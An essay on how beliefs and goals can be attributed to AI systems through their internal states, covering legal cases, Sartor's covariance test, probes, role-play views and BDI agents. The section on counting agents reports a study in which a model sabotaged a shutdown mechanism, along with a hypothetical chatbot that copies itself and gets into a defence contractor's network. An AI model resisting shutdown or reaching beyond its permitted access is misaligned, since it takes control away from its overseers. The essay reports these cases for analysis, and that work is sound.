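# Attributing Beliefs and Goals to AI Systems from Their Internal States

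## What it means to find a belief or a goal inside a machine

Attributing a belief to an AI system means claiming that it takes something to be true, and attributing a goal means claiming that it is directed at some result. People usually base such claims on what the system does. They can also base them on its internal states, such as a value stored in memory, and someone could check those claims by looking inside the system.

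A customer of an online shop might enter another person's name as the buyer without that person's consent. The software stores the name, confirms the order and sends out the goods, and no employee looks at the order. When the shop finds out, its lawyer wants to know whom the customer deceived. Since no employee saw the name, the only candidate left is the software, so the lawyer has to ask whether software can hold a false belief about who is ordering.

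The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive automata and the law*, discussed a case like this one and concluded that the name in the field is the site's belief about its customer, and that the impostor has given the site a false belief. He was writing mainly about software agents, which are programs that carry out a user's instructions on their own, for example by finding and buying goods.

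### Why the law refers to beliefs and goals

Beliefs and desires are about things. The belief that the bank closes at four is about the bank, and the bank's actual hours make it true or false. A desire is about whatever would satisfy it. Philosophers call this property "intentionality", which can be confusing because "intentional" ordinarily means "on purpose". Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, distinguishes the two senses, illustrating the philosophical one with a belief that it is raining and the everyday one with deliberately spilling someone's drink.

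Beliefs and goals in this sense don't require consciousness. The philosopher John Searle held that every mental state is at least potentially conscious. Sartor rejects that view because it would stop us from ascribing beliefs and goals to anything non-human. This is more an argument from convenience than a refutation, but it clarifies what he means by "belief" and "goal". Saying that the shop's software has a false belief in his sense doesn't imply that it experiences anything.

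Lawyers need the concepts of belief and goal because many legal rules depend on them. FindLaw's *Am Jur 2d*, an American legal encyclopedia, defines a mistake in contract law as a belief that does not match the facts, and the relevant belief is the one the party held when making the contract. In criminal law, the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, generally makes guilt depend on whether a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Someone acts purposely towards a result when causing it is his "conscious object". Courts cannot observe beliefs or intentions directly, even in human defendants. Sartor points out that they use behaviour as evidence, so that buying a gun is evidence of an intention to kill.

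The question of whether a machine can be deceived first caused trouble in fraud law. Baroness Scotland (2004) explained in a written statement for the British government that the offence of obtaining services by deception did not cover a person who gave false details to get paid-for data on the internet. The reasoning was that a machine has no mind, so nobody can deceive it. Parliament closed the gap two years later by changing the offence. The Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) explanatory notes describe the new offence as dishonestly making a false representation, with the intention of making a gain or causing a loss. It makes no difference whether a merchant who accepts a misused credit card believes the customer, and a person can make a false representation to a machine, such as a chip-and-PIN terminal. What the software believed therefore no longer matters for that offence in England,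 Wales and Northern Ireland. The customer's state of mind still matters, because a representation is false under the Act only if the person making it knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading.

Sartor thought that legislators who deny machines any mental states have two options, both poor. They can remove words like "belief" and "intention" from the law, which would offend most people's sense of justice, since how we judge an act often depends on what the person knew and wanted. Or they can keep those words for humans and write separate, purely behavioural rules for machines, which would make the law more complex and lead to different outcomes in similar cases. He preferred to interpret these words neutrally enough that they apply to some artificial systems. The Fraud Act suggests that the first option is less drastic than he made it sound, at least when a legislature applies it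 to one party in one offence.

### Three ways to predict a system

Sartor built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), between three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do.

In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical condition and the laws of nature. For example, we can predict that an unplugged computer won't respond to typing. In the design stance, we ignore the physics and predict from what the parts are for. We can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, whatever the bell is made of, provided the machine is in working order.

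Dennett illustrates the intentional stance with a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves by tracing the electrical currents or following the program line by line, but by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The opponent can still predict the machine's moves by treating it as a rational player. This means assuming that it has certain information (where the pieces stand) and certain goals (checkmate, winning material), working out the best move given both, and expecting that move. The method fails if the machine breaks down or if the programmer left a weakness in its play. The same person can adopt the physical stance to repair the machine, the design stance to improve it and the intentional stance to play against it.

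Dennett's definition requires only that we can explain and predict the chess computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. He did not conclude that it really has them, and he was happy for people to call them "belief-analogues", since the predictions come out the same. Bridewell makes a similar point about AlphaGo, the program that played Go against Lee Sedol. People described it as wanting to win, and it did not matter for predicting its moves that nothing inside it had the structure of a want.

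None of this helps the shop's lawyer much. A web form is so simple that the design stance predicts it perfectly well, and ascribing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. But the lawyer's question still has to be answered, and an investigator with access to the software can find the stored name as well as predict what the form will do.

### Sartor's test

What Sartor adds is an account of which internal states count. The state itself can be almost anything: he mentions a chemical in a creature's circulation and a string of characters in a data buffer. It is a belief that some situation exists when two conditions hold:

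- the state covaries with the situation, meaning that the one tends to be present when the other is;
- this covariance enables the system to react suitably to the situation.

He gives two versions of the first condition. In the stricter one, the situation has to activate the system's sensors and start a causal process that ends in the state. In the looser one, the state only has to covary with the situation. A barometer's needle, for example, falls as a storm approaches, but it meets only the looser version because low air pressure, not the storm, moves the needle, and low pressure also causes the storm.

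The shop's site passes either version of the test. Most customers type their own names, so the name in the buyer's field usually matches the person ordering, and the site uses it to deal with that person as the other party to the contract. The site therefore believes, in Sartor's sense, that the registered name belongs to the person who filled in the form or to someone who authorised them. When an impostor fills it in, the site is in the same kind of state, but the name belongs to someone who neither filled in the form nor authorised it. This is misrepresentation, the machine counterpart of a false belief. The test allows for it only because covariance is a tendency for the state and the situation to match. If the match had to be perfect, no state could be false and nobody could deceive a machine. But the tendency has to exist, so on a website where nearly everyone signs up under a joke name,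 the name field carries no belief about who anyone is.

The second condition excludes information that is stored but never used. Suppose the shop's software also records every visitor's screen size in a file that no part of the program reads. The record is accurate, but it is not a belief because it guides nothing. Dennett had made a related point with the example of a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The man possesses the information in it in one sense, but not in the sense in which a chess computer must possess information to choose a move.

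For goals there are again two conditions. A system has the goal of bringing about a result when it has an internal state such that:

- while the system has the state, it tends to achieve the result;
- once it has achieved the result, it abandons the state, or modifies it so that the state stops producing the behaviour.

Sartor's biological example is hunger. An organism short of nutrients enters a biochemical state that pushes it to look for food and eat, and the state ends once it has made up the shortage. His software example is an agent that holds a description of some goods in its task queue, tries to buy them until it succeeds, and then deletes the description. Here too the first condition requires only a tendency, so an agent that never finds a seller still had the goal of buying. A faulty purchasing program that orders the same printer every morning fails the second condition. It reliably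 gets a printer bought, but success changes nothing inside it, so on Sartor's test it does not have the goal of buying a printer.

Sartor also allows a much weaker sense of "wanted", in which a system wanted to perform an action if it contained an instruction to perform it. Almost any program meets that standard for almost anything it does, so we can infer very little from a system meeting it.

Researchers disagree about whether this is the right kind of test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts the system's behaviour, while *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

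### Where to look in a neural network

In Sartor's examples, the buyer's field and the task queue are easy to identify because a programmer created and named them. Many of the systems that now raise the question are neural networks, whose parts are unlabeled.

A neural network is a very long calculation on lists of numbers. In a simple version, each small unit multiplies its incoming numbers by fixed factors called weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if a unit with weights 2 and −1 receives 3 and 4, the sum is 2×3 − 1×4 = 2, and it passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and it passes on 0. These outputs, called activations, change with the input even though the weights stay the same. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. An automatic training procedure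 sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the network computes new activations for each input.

We can't tell from the weights alone whether a network took today's customer to be genuine, because the weights are the same whoever is ordering. That state has to be in the activations, although the weights determine what those activations will be.

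A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. The network's layers transform these lists, and the last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. The software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

To find out what the activations represent, researchers use probes. Suppose a language model handles the shop's orders by chat, and a researcher has a thousand conversations with customers who gave their own names and a thousand with impostors. She records the activations at one layer, a list of numbers *h* for each conversation, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A common kind of probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient from a list *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and outputs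 "impostor" if the total, *w*·*h* + *b*, is above zero. If the probe also sorts new conversations correctly, the activations carry information about whether the name is false. This is relevant to covariance, but it does not show that the model uses the information, because the researcher trained the probe, and a probe can pick up a pattern that plays no part in what the model does next.

For that she needs an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations while the model is running. She might push them in the direction *w* during a conversation with a genuine customer, or copy in activations from a conversation with an impostor. If the model then asks for proof of identity when it otherwise wouldn't, she has evidence that the state guides behaviour. Both methods test the model at only one moment, on one text, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that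 a language model's beliefs change easily with context.

A language model alone only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model a list of available tools, such as a web search and a payment service, and checks its output for requests in an agreed format. When it finds one, it runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit. Such an agent can do the job of Sartor's purchasing agent: search, compare, pay, read the confirmation and stop. But it may have no task queue from which the completed task is removed. The instruction to buy the goods typically stays in the text after the purchase, so if the agent has given up the goal, the change must lie in how that instruction now affects the model's activations.

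The four conditions in Sartor's test call for different evidence, and the sections that follow take them one at a time.

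## Deciding what counts as a belief or goal, and whose it is

An investigator using Sartor's test looks for a state inside the system. Before she starts, she has to make two decisions that nothing she finds inside can settle: whether a belief must be something inside the system or behaving like a believer is enough, and which system she is asking about. "The AI" that served a customer could be a file of weights, a single conversation, or the whole company behind the website.

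### Two programs that make the same moves

To show how much depends on the standard, Sartor imagined two programs that play draughts (checkers). One considers its opponent's possible replies and picks the move most likely to lead to a stronger position. The other looks up its moves in an enormous table that lists a move for every possible position. Given the same position, the two programs always make the same move.

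An opponent who has left her king unprotected might say that the calculating program wants to take it. Her account of belief and desire determines whether she can say the same of the table program.

An interpretationist can attribute beliefs and goals to a system without examining its internal states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The best argument for this view is that we already rely on it with each other. We judge whether a colleague thinks the meeting is at three by what she says and does, without scanning her brain. The standard also works for companies, which have nothing like a brain. Sartor explains Microsoft's decision to market a new version of its operating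 system by what the company wants and expects, without needing to know which employees, if any, have those thoughts.

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to address a puzzle about language models. A model can invent a name for something new and use the name to refer to it. If the model only passes on meaning from human writing, as a photocopier does, it is hard to explain how the new name gets its reference. An intention to refer to the thing would explain it, and an interpretationist can attribute that intention to the model without claiming that the model is conscious or even intelligent.

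One worry is that people attribute minds too readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall the Heider-Simmel animation, whose viewers saw pursuit and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. An interpretationist can reply that an attribution must help predict behavior, however natural it feels. Dennett, quoted in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), asked for systems that are "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and calling a triangle frightened doesn't help predict anything after the film ends. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, similarly holds that an AI agent should adapt robustly, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chatbot that accepts a customer as genuine when she types in capitals and challenges her otherwise is a poor candidate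 for having beliefs about her identity, since attributing them to it wouldn't help anyone predict its behavior.

List notes that many people will still object that this makes agency too dependent on the interpreter. Dispositionalists avoid that objection by treating a belief as a set of tendencies to act and react, which a system has whether or not anybody finds it useful to interpret it. In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes the ice is thin will skate warily and warn other people. One attraction of the view is that it allows for partial beliefs. If the shop's chatbot calls a customer genuine but won't ship her order without proof of identity, a dispositionalist can describe these mixed tendencies without having to decide whether the chatbot believes she is genuine.

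A dispositionalist wants evidence of what the system would do in situations that haven't come up. Investigators can get more of this evidence from software than from people, because they can rerun a saved conversation with one detail changed. But such reruns can't distinguish the draughts programs, which make the same moves in every possible position. The programs therefore have the same tendencies in play, and a dispositionalist has to treat them alike.

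### What the internal-state view adds

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended representationalism, the view that believing something means having an internal representation with that content and using it the way beliefs are used, for instance in reasoning and in choosing what to do. He also thought that these representations are structured like sentences. The internal-state view adopts representationalism without assuming this sentence-like structure.

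*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal item that carries the information, such as a stored number or a pattern of activations, and the content is what that item represents. On the shop's website, the vehicle is a string of characters in the buyer's field and the content is who is ordering.

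The best argument for the internal-state view is that it explains why pieces of behaviour go together. Suppose the calculating program scores positions by counting 1 for each of its ordinary pieces and 3 for each king. If a programmer changes the 3 to a 5, the program will give up more pieces to gain or protect a king, in a huge number of positions it has never encountered. "It values kings highly" therefore describes a part of the program that affects its play. The table program has no such part, so the programmer would have to rewrite the affected rows one at a time to get the same change.

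The table program has beliefs too, by Sartor's two conditions. It has to store the current position to find the right row, and that stored position covaries with the board and lets the program respond suitably. By those conditions, it believes that its opponent has a king on a certain square, but it has no state about what the opponent might do next. As Sartor describes it, the internal-state view also requires the system to work in ways that amount to handling its information rationally. The table program hardly meets this requirement, since it only matches the position to a row. An investigator who takes this view should therefore ask about one belief or goal at a time, because asking whether the program "has a mind" would hide these differences.

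The view is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has labelled which of its internal states carry content. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reviewed the main philosophical theories of representation, including those based on information, causation and structural resemblance, and argued that language models satisfy key conditions from them. They treated a model's dispositions to act as a separate question, so on their approach finding representations is only part of finding beliefs.

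*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a procedure for the remaining part. Researchers list the functions characteristic of belief, of desire and of intention, and check which list a candidate state fits. If it fits exactly one, they classify it accordingly. The paper argues that in standard cases "ecological worries" undermine the use of interpretability tools for this purpose, and that researchers also need to study behaviour.

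Williams and colleagues also object to treating behaviour and mechanism as rivals. Many mechanisms can produce the same performance on a task, as the draughts programs show, but careful study of errors and odd cases can reveal signs of one mechanism over another. Those programs make identical moves, but timing might distinguish them without anyone looking inside. A program that calculates will usually need longer for complicated positions than for simple ones, while a lookup should take about the same time for all of them.

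### Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. Block imagined programmers who write out all the sensible ones in advance, and a machine that finds one matching the exchange so far and types its next line. The machine would converse as well as a person for an hour, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence of its own, because the intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

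Block was arguing about intelligence and Sartor about beliefs and goals, but both reasoned that if two systems can behave identically while only one has the property, then the property isn't a matter of behaviour alone. An interpretationist can reject Block's intuition about the machine or point out that nobody could build it. Draughts is about as large a game as a lookup table could conceivably cover. Jonathan Schaeffer's team, which solved the English version in 2007, put the number of possible positions at about 5 × 10²⁰. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, strings of just 20 tokens, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish, but even a minute fraction of them would be far too many for a model with a trillion (10¹²) weights to store.

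So a language model that answers a wide range of new questions well can't be looking its answers up in a complete table. This helps the interpretationist, because good behaviour in a system of limited size is then evidence of some structure inside, though it doesn't show which structure. The model can still rely on memorised passages and shortcuts in the particular case that ends up in court.

### Searle's requirement

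On Searle's view, neither draughts program believes anything, because neither has states that could become conscious. His reason is better than Sartor's brief dismissal suggests. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle argued that only the way the thing appears to that person settles which of the two they want, and that nothing about their behaviour or nerve cells does. He concluded that a state that could never become conscious has no definite content.

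The shop's software has a simple version of this problem. The name in the buyer's field usually matches both the person ordering and the cardholder, so covariance alone doesn't determine which of them the software has a belief about. Someone who holds the internal-state view can answer by looking at how the software uses the name. If it puts the name on the contract and checks the card separately, the belief is about who is ordering. That answer seems adequate for a web form, though Searle would say that the programmers and lawyers supply the belief's content.

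Searle requires evidence of consciousness, so an investigator who adopts his requirement cannot establish that a system has beliefs or goals from probes or behaviour alone. Sartor instead separates two capacities that Searle treated as one. A system has direct intentionality when others can explain its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. It has reflexive intentionality when it can also view itself as having beliefs and projects, and adjust its conduct to fit that view better. Sartor thought that people and organisations have both capacities and that software agents have only direct intentionality, which was enough for his purposes. Today it is harder to be sure that software lacks the reflexive kind. Ward cites experiments in which language models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, apparently by drawing on internal information. He found no tests of whether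 a model can evaluate itself and change as a result.

### Using both standards

Sartor thought that lawyers don't have to choose between interpreting a system's behaviour and examining its internal states. The two approaches usually agree, since a system that behaves like a believer generally does so because it has suitable states. He also thought that they serve people in different positions. The other party to a deal has to decide what beliefs and goals to attribute to the system from its behaviour alone, while someone who can inspect the system can check whether it really has them.

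The results differ when the behaviour is misleading. Suppose the shop's software tells a customer that a printer will ship tomorrow, while its stock variable reads zero. The customer reasonably assumes that the software believes the printer is in stock, but its internal state represents the opposite. For contracts, Sartor argues that the owner has to accept the beliefs and intentions that the other party attributed to the system in good faith, if they are a reasonable reading of its behaviour under the applicable conventions. On this view, the shop is bound by the sale even if it can show that the variable read zero.

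The variable matters more if the customer says the software lied to her. If the variable had wrongly been five while the shelf was empty, she would have received the same message, and the software would have been mistaken. If the variable was zero, she has some evidence that the software sent a message contrary to its own information, though she would still have to show that the part of the program that wrote the message had access to the variable.

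Some rules need both standpoints. If a shop's software offers a €1,000 laptop for €10 because of a decisive mistake, Sartor would let the shop avoid the contract if the customer should have realised from the software's behaviour that it was mistaken. This requires both that the software really made the mistake and that the mistake was visible from outside. So his claim works reasonably well for contracts, where lawyers already distinguish what a party meant from what the other side could reasonably take it to mean. It is less useful for a rule that depends on whether someone "knew" something but doesn't specify a standpoint.

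### Whether a language model has stable states

All this assumes there is something stable to interpret or find, which many researchers doubt in the case of language models. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the better these models imitate human language, the more easily we see them as more human than they are. Words like "knows" and "believes" strengthen this tendency.

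Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated the doubt with a guessing game a year later, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose the object at the start, but the chatbot doesn't have to, since it only needs to keep its answers consistent. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well, because the software picks each token partly at random.

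The game is good evidence that a chatbot can write "I've thought of something" when it hasn't settled on anything. The game doesn't show that the chatbot has no stable states at all. By the last question the chatbot has said, for example, that the object is alive and smaller than a cat, and whatever it names has to fit those answers. It is keeping track of its answers, even if it never had an object in mind.

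In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, the philosopher Simon Goldstein wrote that, as he understands his work with Harvey Lederman on role play, each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks sceptics are often wrong to look for stability across conversations, and he suspects that much of the talk of personas comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. If he is right, a model that gives opposite answers in two conversations is no more incoherent than two people who disagree.

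Contradictions within one conversation would still be a problem for him, and experiments would have to establish how coherent a model's apparent beliefs are. Freire and colleagues point out that accuracy can decline over long conversations. They add that even perfect consistency wouldn't show that users are right to attribute beliefs, because it might only strengthen the illusion that the model has them. This is a fair warning to anyone who can examine only the conversation, but it doesn't settle what an investigator would find in the activations.

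In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a 2025 manuscript, Chalmers more cautiously says that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that it has the belief, and Chalmers leaves open whether it really does. This is interpretationism without the claim that being interpretable is all there is to believing. It lets people discuss what a chatbot takes to be true without first settling whether it has real beliefs, but it doesn't answer Freire and colleagues' question of when attributing real beliefs is correct.

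How stable a representation needs to be also depends on the case. An impostor's order might take ten minutes. If the shop's model represents her as the genuine customer throughout and acts accordingly, it doesn't matter that the model would have represented her differently in another conversation.

### Who or what has the belief

In the manuscript, Chalmers mainly asks what a chatbot's user is talking to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates: the model itself, a hardware instance (the model running on particular machines), a virtual instance, and a thread.

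The model, meaning the weights, is a poor candidate for the holder of most beliefs about a conversation, because the weights are the same whoever is typing. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a provider may process successive parts of one conversation on machines in different countries, and each of those machines also works on other people's conversations.

Chalmers's own answer is the thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, compares it to Amazon's shopping cart. Many machines around the world run the cart, and none of them is the cart, but a customer can put a book in it today and find the book there tomorrow. A thread persists in a similar way, as a series of computations linked by the record of the conversation. Congdon objects that this account focuses too much on machinery and leaves out what the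 chatbot experiences, if anything. The objection matters less to an investigator asking only about beliefs in Sartor's sense.

Jonathan Birch raises a harder problem. Because several models may contribute to one conversation, he concludes that no single, continuous mind corresponds to the character the user seems to be talking to. Keeling and Street (2026) try to answer him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, where they defend the plausibility of the view that characters really have minds. They look for these minds in patterns across the conversation instead of inside any one model. An interpretationist can easily accept this, but someone who holds the internal-state view has to find a state that survives the switch from one model to the next. She could start with the written record of the conversation, which does survive.

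### Playing a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds defended the view that a chatbot role-plays a character. During its first stage of training, a language model learns to continue text of every kind, including novels, forum arguments and advertisements. To do this well, it has to produce what a certain sort of speaker would say next. Developers then use further training and written instructions to make it continue conversations as a helpful assistant. On this view, a chatbot that writes "I believe you" is supplying a line for the assistant character, and the belief belongs to that character. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly proposes treating conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

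Representing a character's belief is different from having the belief. To write the play, Shakespeare had to keep track of Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful, but he didn't share it. He also had to keep track of the fact that she was faithful. A model that continues a story about a deceived husband likewise needs to represent both what the husband believes and what is true in the story. Someone who found a state in its activations corresponding to "she was unfaithful" would have found a representation of what the husband believes.

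Whether a belief or goal belongs to the model or only to a character it plays depends on how the internal state guides what the model does. Othello's jealousy affected the lines Shakespeare wrote for him, but not how Shakespeare lived. We can't draw that contrast for a chatbot that only talks, but we can once software connects the model to tools. Suppose a model plays a salesman who trusts every customer, and a suspicious order comes in. If the model sends the order to the fraud team, the salesman's trust affects only the dialogue. If the model puts the order straight through because of that trust, it is much harder to say that the trust is only part of the act.

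Goldstein's comment lets us accept most of the role-play view and still attribute beliefs. If each conversation is an agent, different conversations can involve different characters with different beliefs, and those beliefs can rest on real representations. Unlike Othello, the assistant may have no author behind it with separate opinions, though this has to be checked for each model.

### One false statement, five bearers

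Suppose the shop instructs its language model to play Max, a cheerful salesman, and gives it a leaflet that lists a two-year warranty on a printer. The managers have cut the warranty to one year and updated the product database, but they forgot to update the leaflet. When a customer asks Max about the printer, the software around the model looks up the price in the database, and the result includes the new warranty period. Max tells her that the warranty lasts two years. She buys the printer, it breaks after eighteen months, and she wants to know whether the AI believed what it told her.

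| Bearer | How long it took the warranty to be |
| --- | --- |
| The weights | No view: training ended before the printer went on sale |
| This run of the model | Unknown without further evidence: it had both figures in its text |
| Max, the character | Two years |
| The model with its tools and database | One year, at least when it processes claims |
| The firm | One year: its managers made the change |

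Max made an honest mistake. The firm knew the truth, and if its knowledge is what counts, the customer has some basis for claiming that it misled her. The answer depends on the activations only when the question is about the run. The model may have ignored the database result and relied on the leaflet, or it may have treated one year as correct and written "two years" because that is what Max would say.

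The table also shows how an investigator could go wrong by changing bearers partway through. She might find the correct figure in the database and a different one in Max's statement, and accuse "the AI" of lying. But unless the correct figure reached whatever produced the statement, no single bearer both knew the truth and said something else. To avoid this mistake, she should name the bearer before she looks and require that both the belief and the action belong to it.

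Sartor described an online business in which the managers don't know individual prices, the programmers don't know which contracts the software makes, and the software lacks the information that led employees to set its parameters. Because the business as a whole pursues its objectives using the information available to it, he was prepared to say that it knows what is in its contracts even where no single part does. An interpretationist can easily accept this. On the internal-state view, the claim also needs some evidence that the parts communicate, because stored information that nothing uses doesn't count as a belief.

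### Counting agents

Some systems contain many candidates of the same kind for the holder of a belief or goal. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines someone in 2030 accepting a chatbot's offer to speed up her internet connection. The chatbot makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of smaller models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. There might have been one AI agent at work, eighteen, or many more.

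The three authors propose counting agents by their goals, and explain the idea with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Betty does something wrong and everyone blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose instead that each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants. Then Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will deter them, so for deterrence they count as one agent with two bodies.

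By this standard, seventeen copies that share a single goal could form one agent, even though each has its own conversation. Goldstein's comment treats each conversation as an agent, which seems to make seventeen. The two counts suit different purposes. Arbel and colleagues want to know whom a penalty would influence, whereas an investigator who wants to know what a system believed when it sent a message needs to examine the copy that sent it, because the other copies may have had different information.

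Counting agents by their goals is also circular, because we have to know the goals before we can count the agents. Arbel and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for groups of AI systems that behave as if they were rationally pursuing shared goals. They admit that this is risky, since two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Evidence from models' internal representations would help, but they think nobody yet understands those representations well enough to provide it.

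An experiment on shutdown shows how uncertain the behavioural evidence can be. Ending a conversation is a shutdown if each conversation is an agent, but does little harm if the agent consists of all the copies of a model. Arbel and colleagues report that Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found OpenAI's o3 model sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies. But the statement about the only copy also resembles science fiction, and a model might respond by playing a machine that fights for its life, which the behaviour in this experiment doesn't distinguish from caring about its copies.

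The three authors propose that the law let AI systems run a new kind of company, which humans would own and which could hold property and be sued. They expect the systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, so that the company itself becomes a countable agent. Courts would then have a defendant, but they still wouldn't know what any of the systems inside the company believed. To find that out, an investigator still has to begin with the particular run that performed the act and add other components only where their states influenced the act.

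## Reading beliefs and goals in programs that store them explicitly

Some programs store their beliefs in one labelled place and their goals in another, because their designers started from a theory of how people decide what to do. An investigator can open such a program and read both. This is the easiest case for the internal-state view, though the labels can still be misleading.

### From a theory of intention to a program

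The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are a distinct mental state that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. In Bridewell's account, an intention stores the result of a person's thinking, so someone who decides in the morning to go to the bakery later doesn't have to weigh the options again at noon. Because she is committed to going, other people can count on it, and she can already plan a sandwich for tomorrow's lunch.

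Computer scientists turned this idea into the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives an engineering argument for it, using the example of air traffic control. A program that schedules landings needs a store of beliefs because it can't sense everything at once. Only some aircraft report the wind at any moment, so the program has to remember earlier reports. It also needs information about its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01, and these may conflict.

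The reason to store intentions as well is that conditions change while the program is working. If a program scheduling landings recalculated the whole sequence whenever the wind shifted, it might still be calculating as the planes came in. But if it never reconsidered, it could stick to a sequence that had become impossible. In OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport, the scheduling program kept its chosen sequence until it believed every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer arrive on time.

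A typical BDI agent, as de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan describe it in *BDI Agent Architectures*, has four parts:

- a belief base, which lists what the agent takes to be true;
- a set of goals, which are situations to bring about;
- a plan library of recipes that programmers wrote in advance, each with a trigger and a condition that the agent's beliefs must meet;
- intentions, each of which is a stack of plans, where the agent works on the top plan while those below wait for it to finish.

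In each cycle, the program takes in new events, updates its beliefs, selects plans that respond to the events, and carries out one step of the plan at the top of a stack. Rao and Georgeff's version ends each cycle by removing the goals and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

### Buying a laptop for under €900

A user might tell a BDI agent to buy a laptop for under €900. Simple versions of such an agent have long existed. In *Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White mention eBay's option of bidding automatically up to a maximum the user sets.

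The agent in this example has three plans. "Buy" responds to the goal of having bought a laptop by finding offers and then placing an order. "Search" requests prices from shops. "Order" sends an order to a shop and waits for confirmation, but it applies only if the agent believes that the shop's price is below the limit.

| What happens | Beliefs | Goals | Intention stack, top plan first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
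| The instruction arrives | None | Laptop bought for under €900 | Empty |
| The agent selects a plan | None | Laptop bought for under €900 | Buy |
| Buy reaches its first step | None | Laptop bought for under €900 | Search; Buy |
| The shops reply | Shop A: €949; Shop B: €879 | Laptop bought for under €900 | Buy |
| Buy reaches its second step | Shop A: €949; Shop B: €879 | Laptop bought for under €900 | Order from B; Buy |
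| Shop B confirms the order | Shop A: €949; Shop B: €879; laptop bought for €879 | None | Empty |

The entry "Shop B: €879" is a belief by Sartor's test. The agent writes the entry when the shop's reply arrives, so it usually matches the shop's price. It also meets the stricter version of the covariance condition, because the reply causes the entry. The entry guides what the agent does, since "Order" checks it against the limit. The agent would not have ordered if the entry had been €929. If Shop B had advertised €879 but charged €929, the entry would have been a false belief, and the investigator could trace it to the shop's reply.

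The entry in the goals column meets both conditions for a goal. While it is there, the agent's actions tend to lead to a laptop purchase, and the agent removes the entry after the confirmation. If both shops had charged more than €900, the entry would have stayed and the agent could have searched again later.

"Order from B" meets the same two conditions, because it leads the agent to order from that shop and disappears once the agent has done so. The agent therefore had the goal of buying from Shop B, but only as a means to its goal of buying a laptop. If Shop B had been closed, the agent could have dropped that goal and kept looking. This difference would matter if Shop A complained that the agent aimed to favour its competitor, because the agent's stored data show that it chose Shop B for its price.

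The €900 limit is part of the description of what would satisfy the goal. It is not a belief or a separate goal, and the agent does nothing to bring it about.

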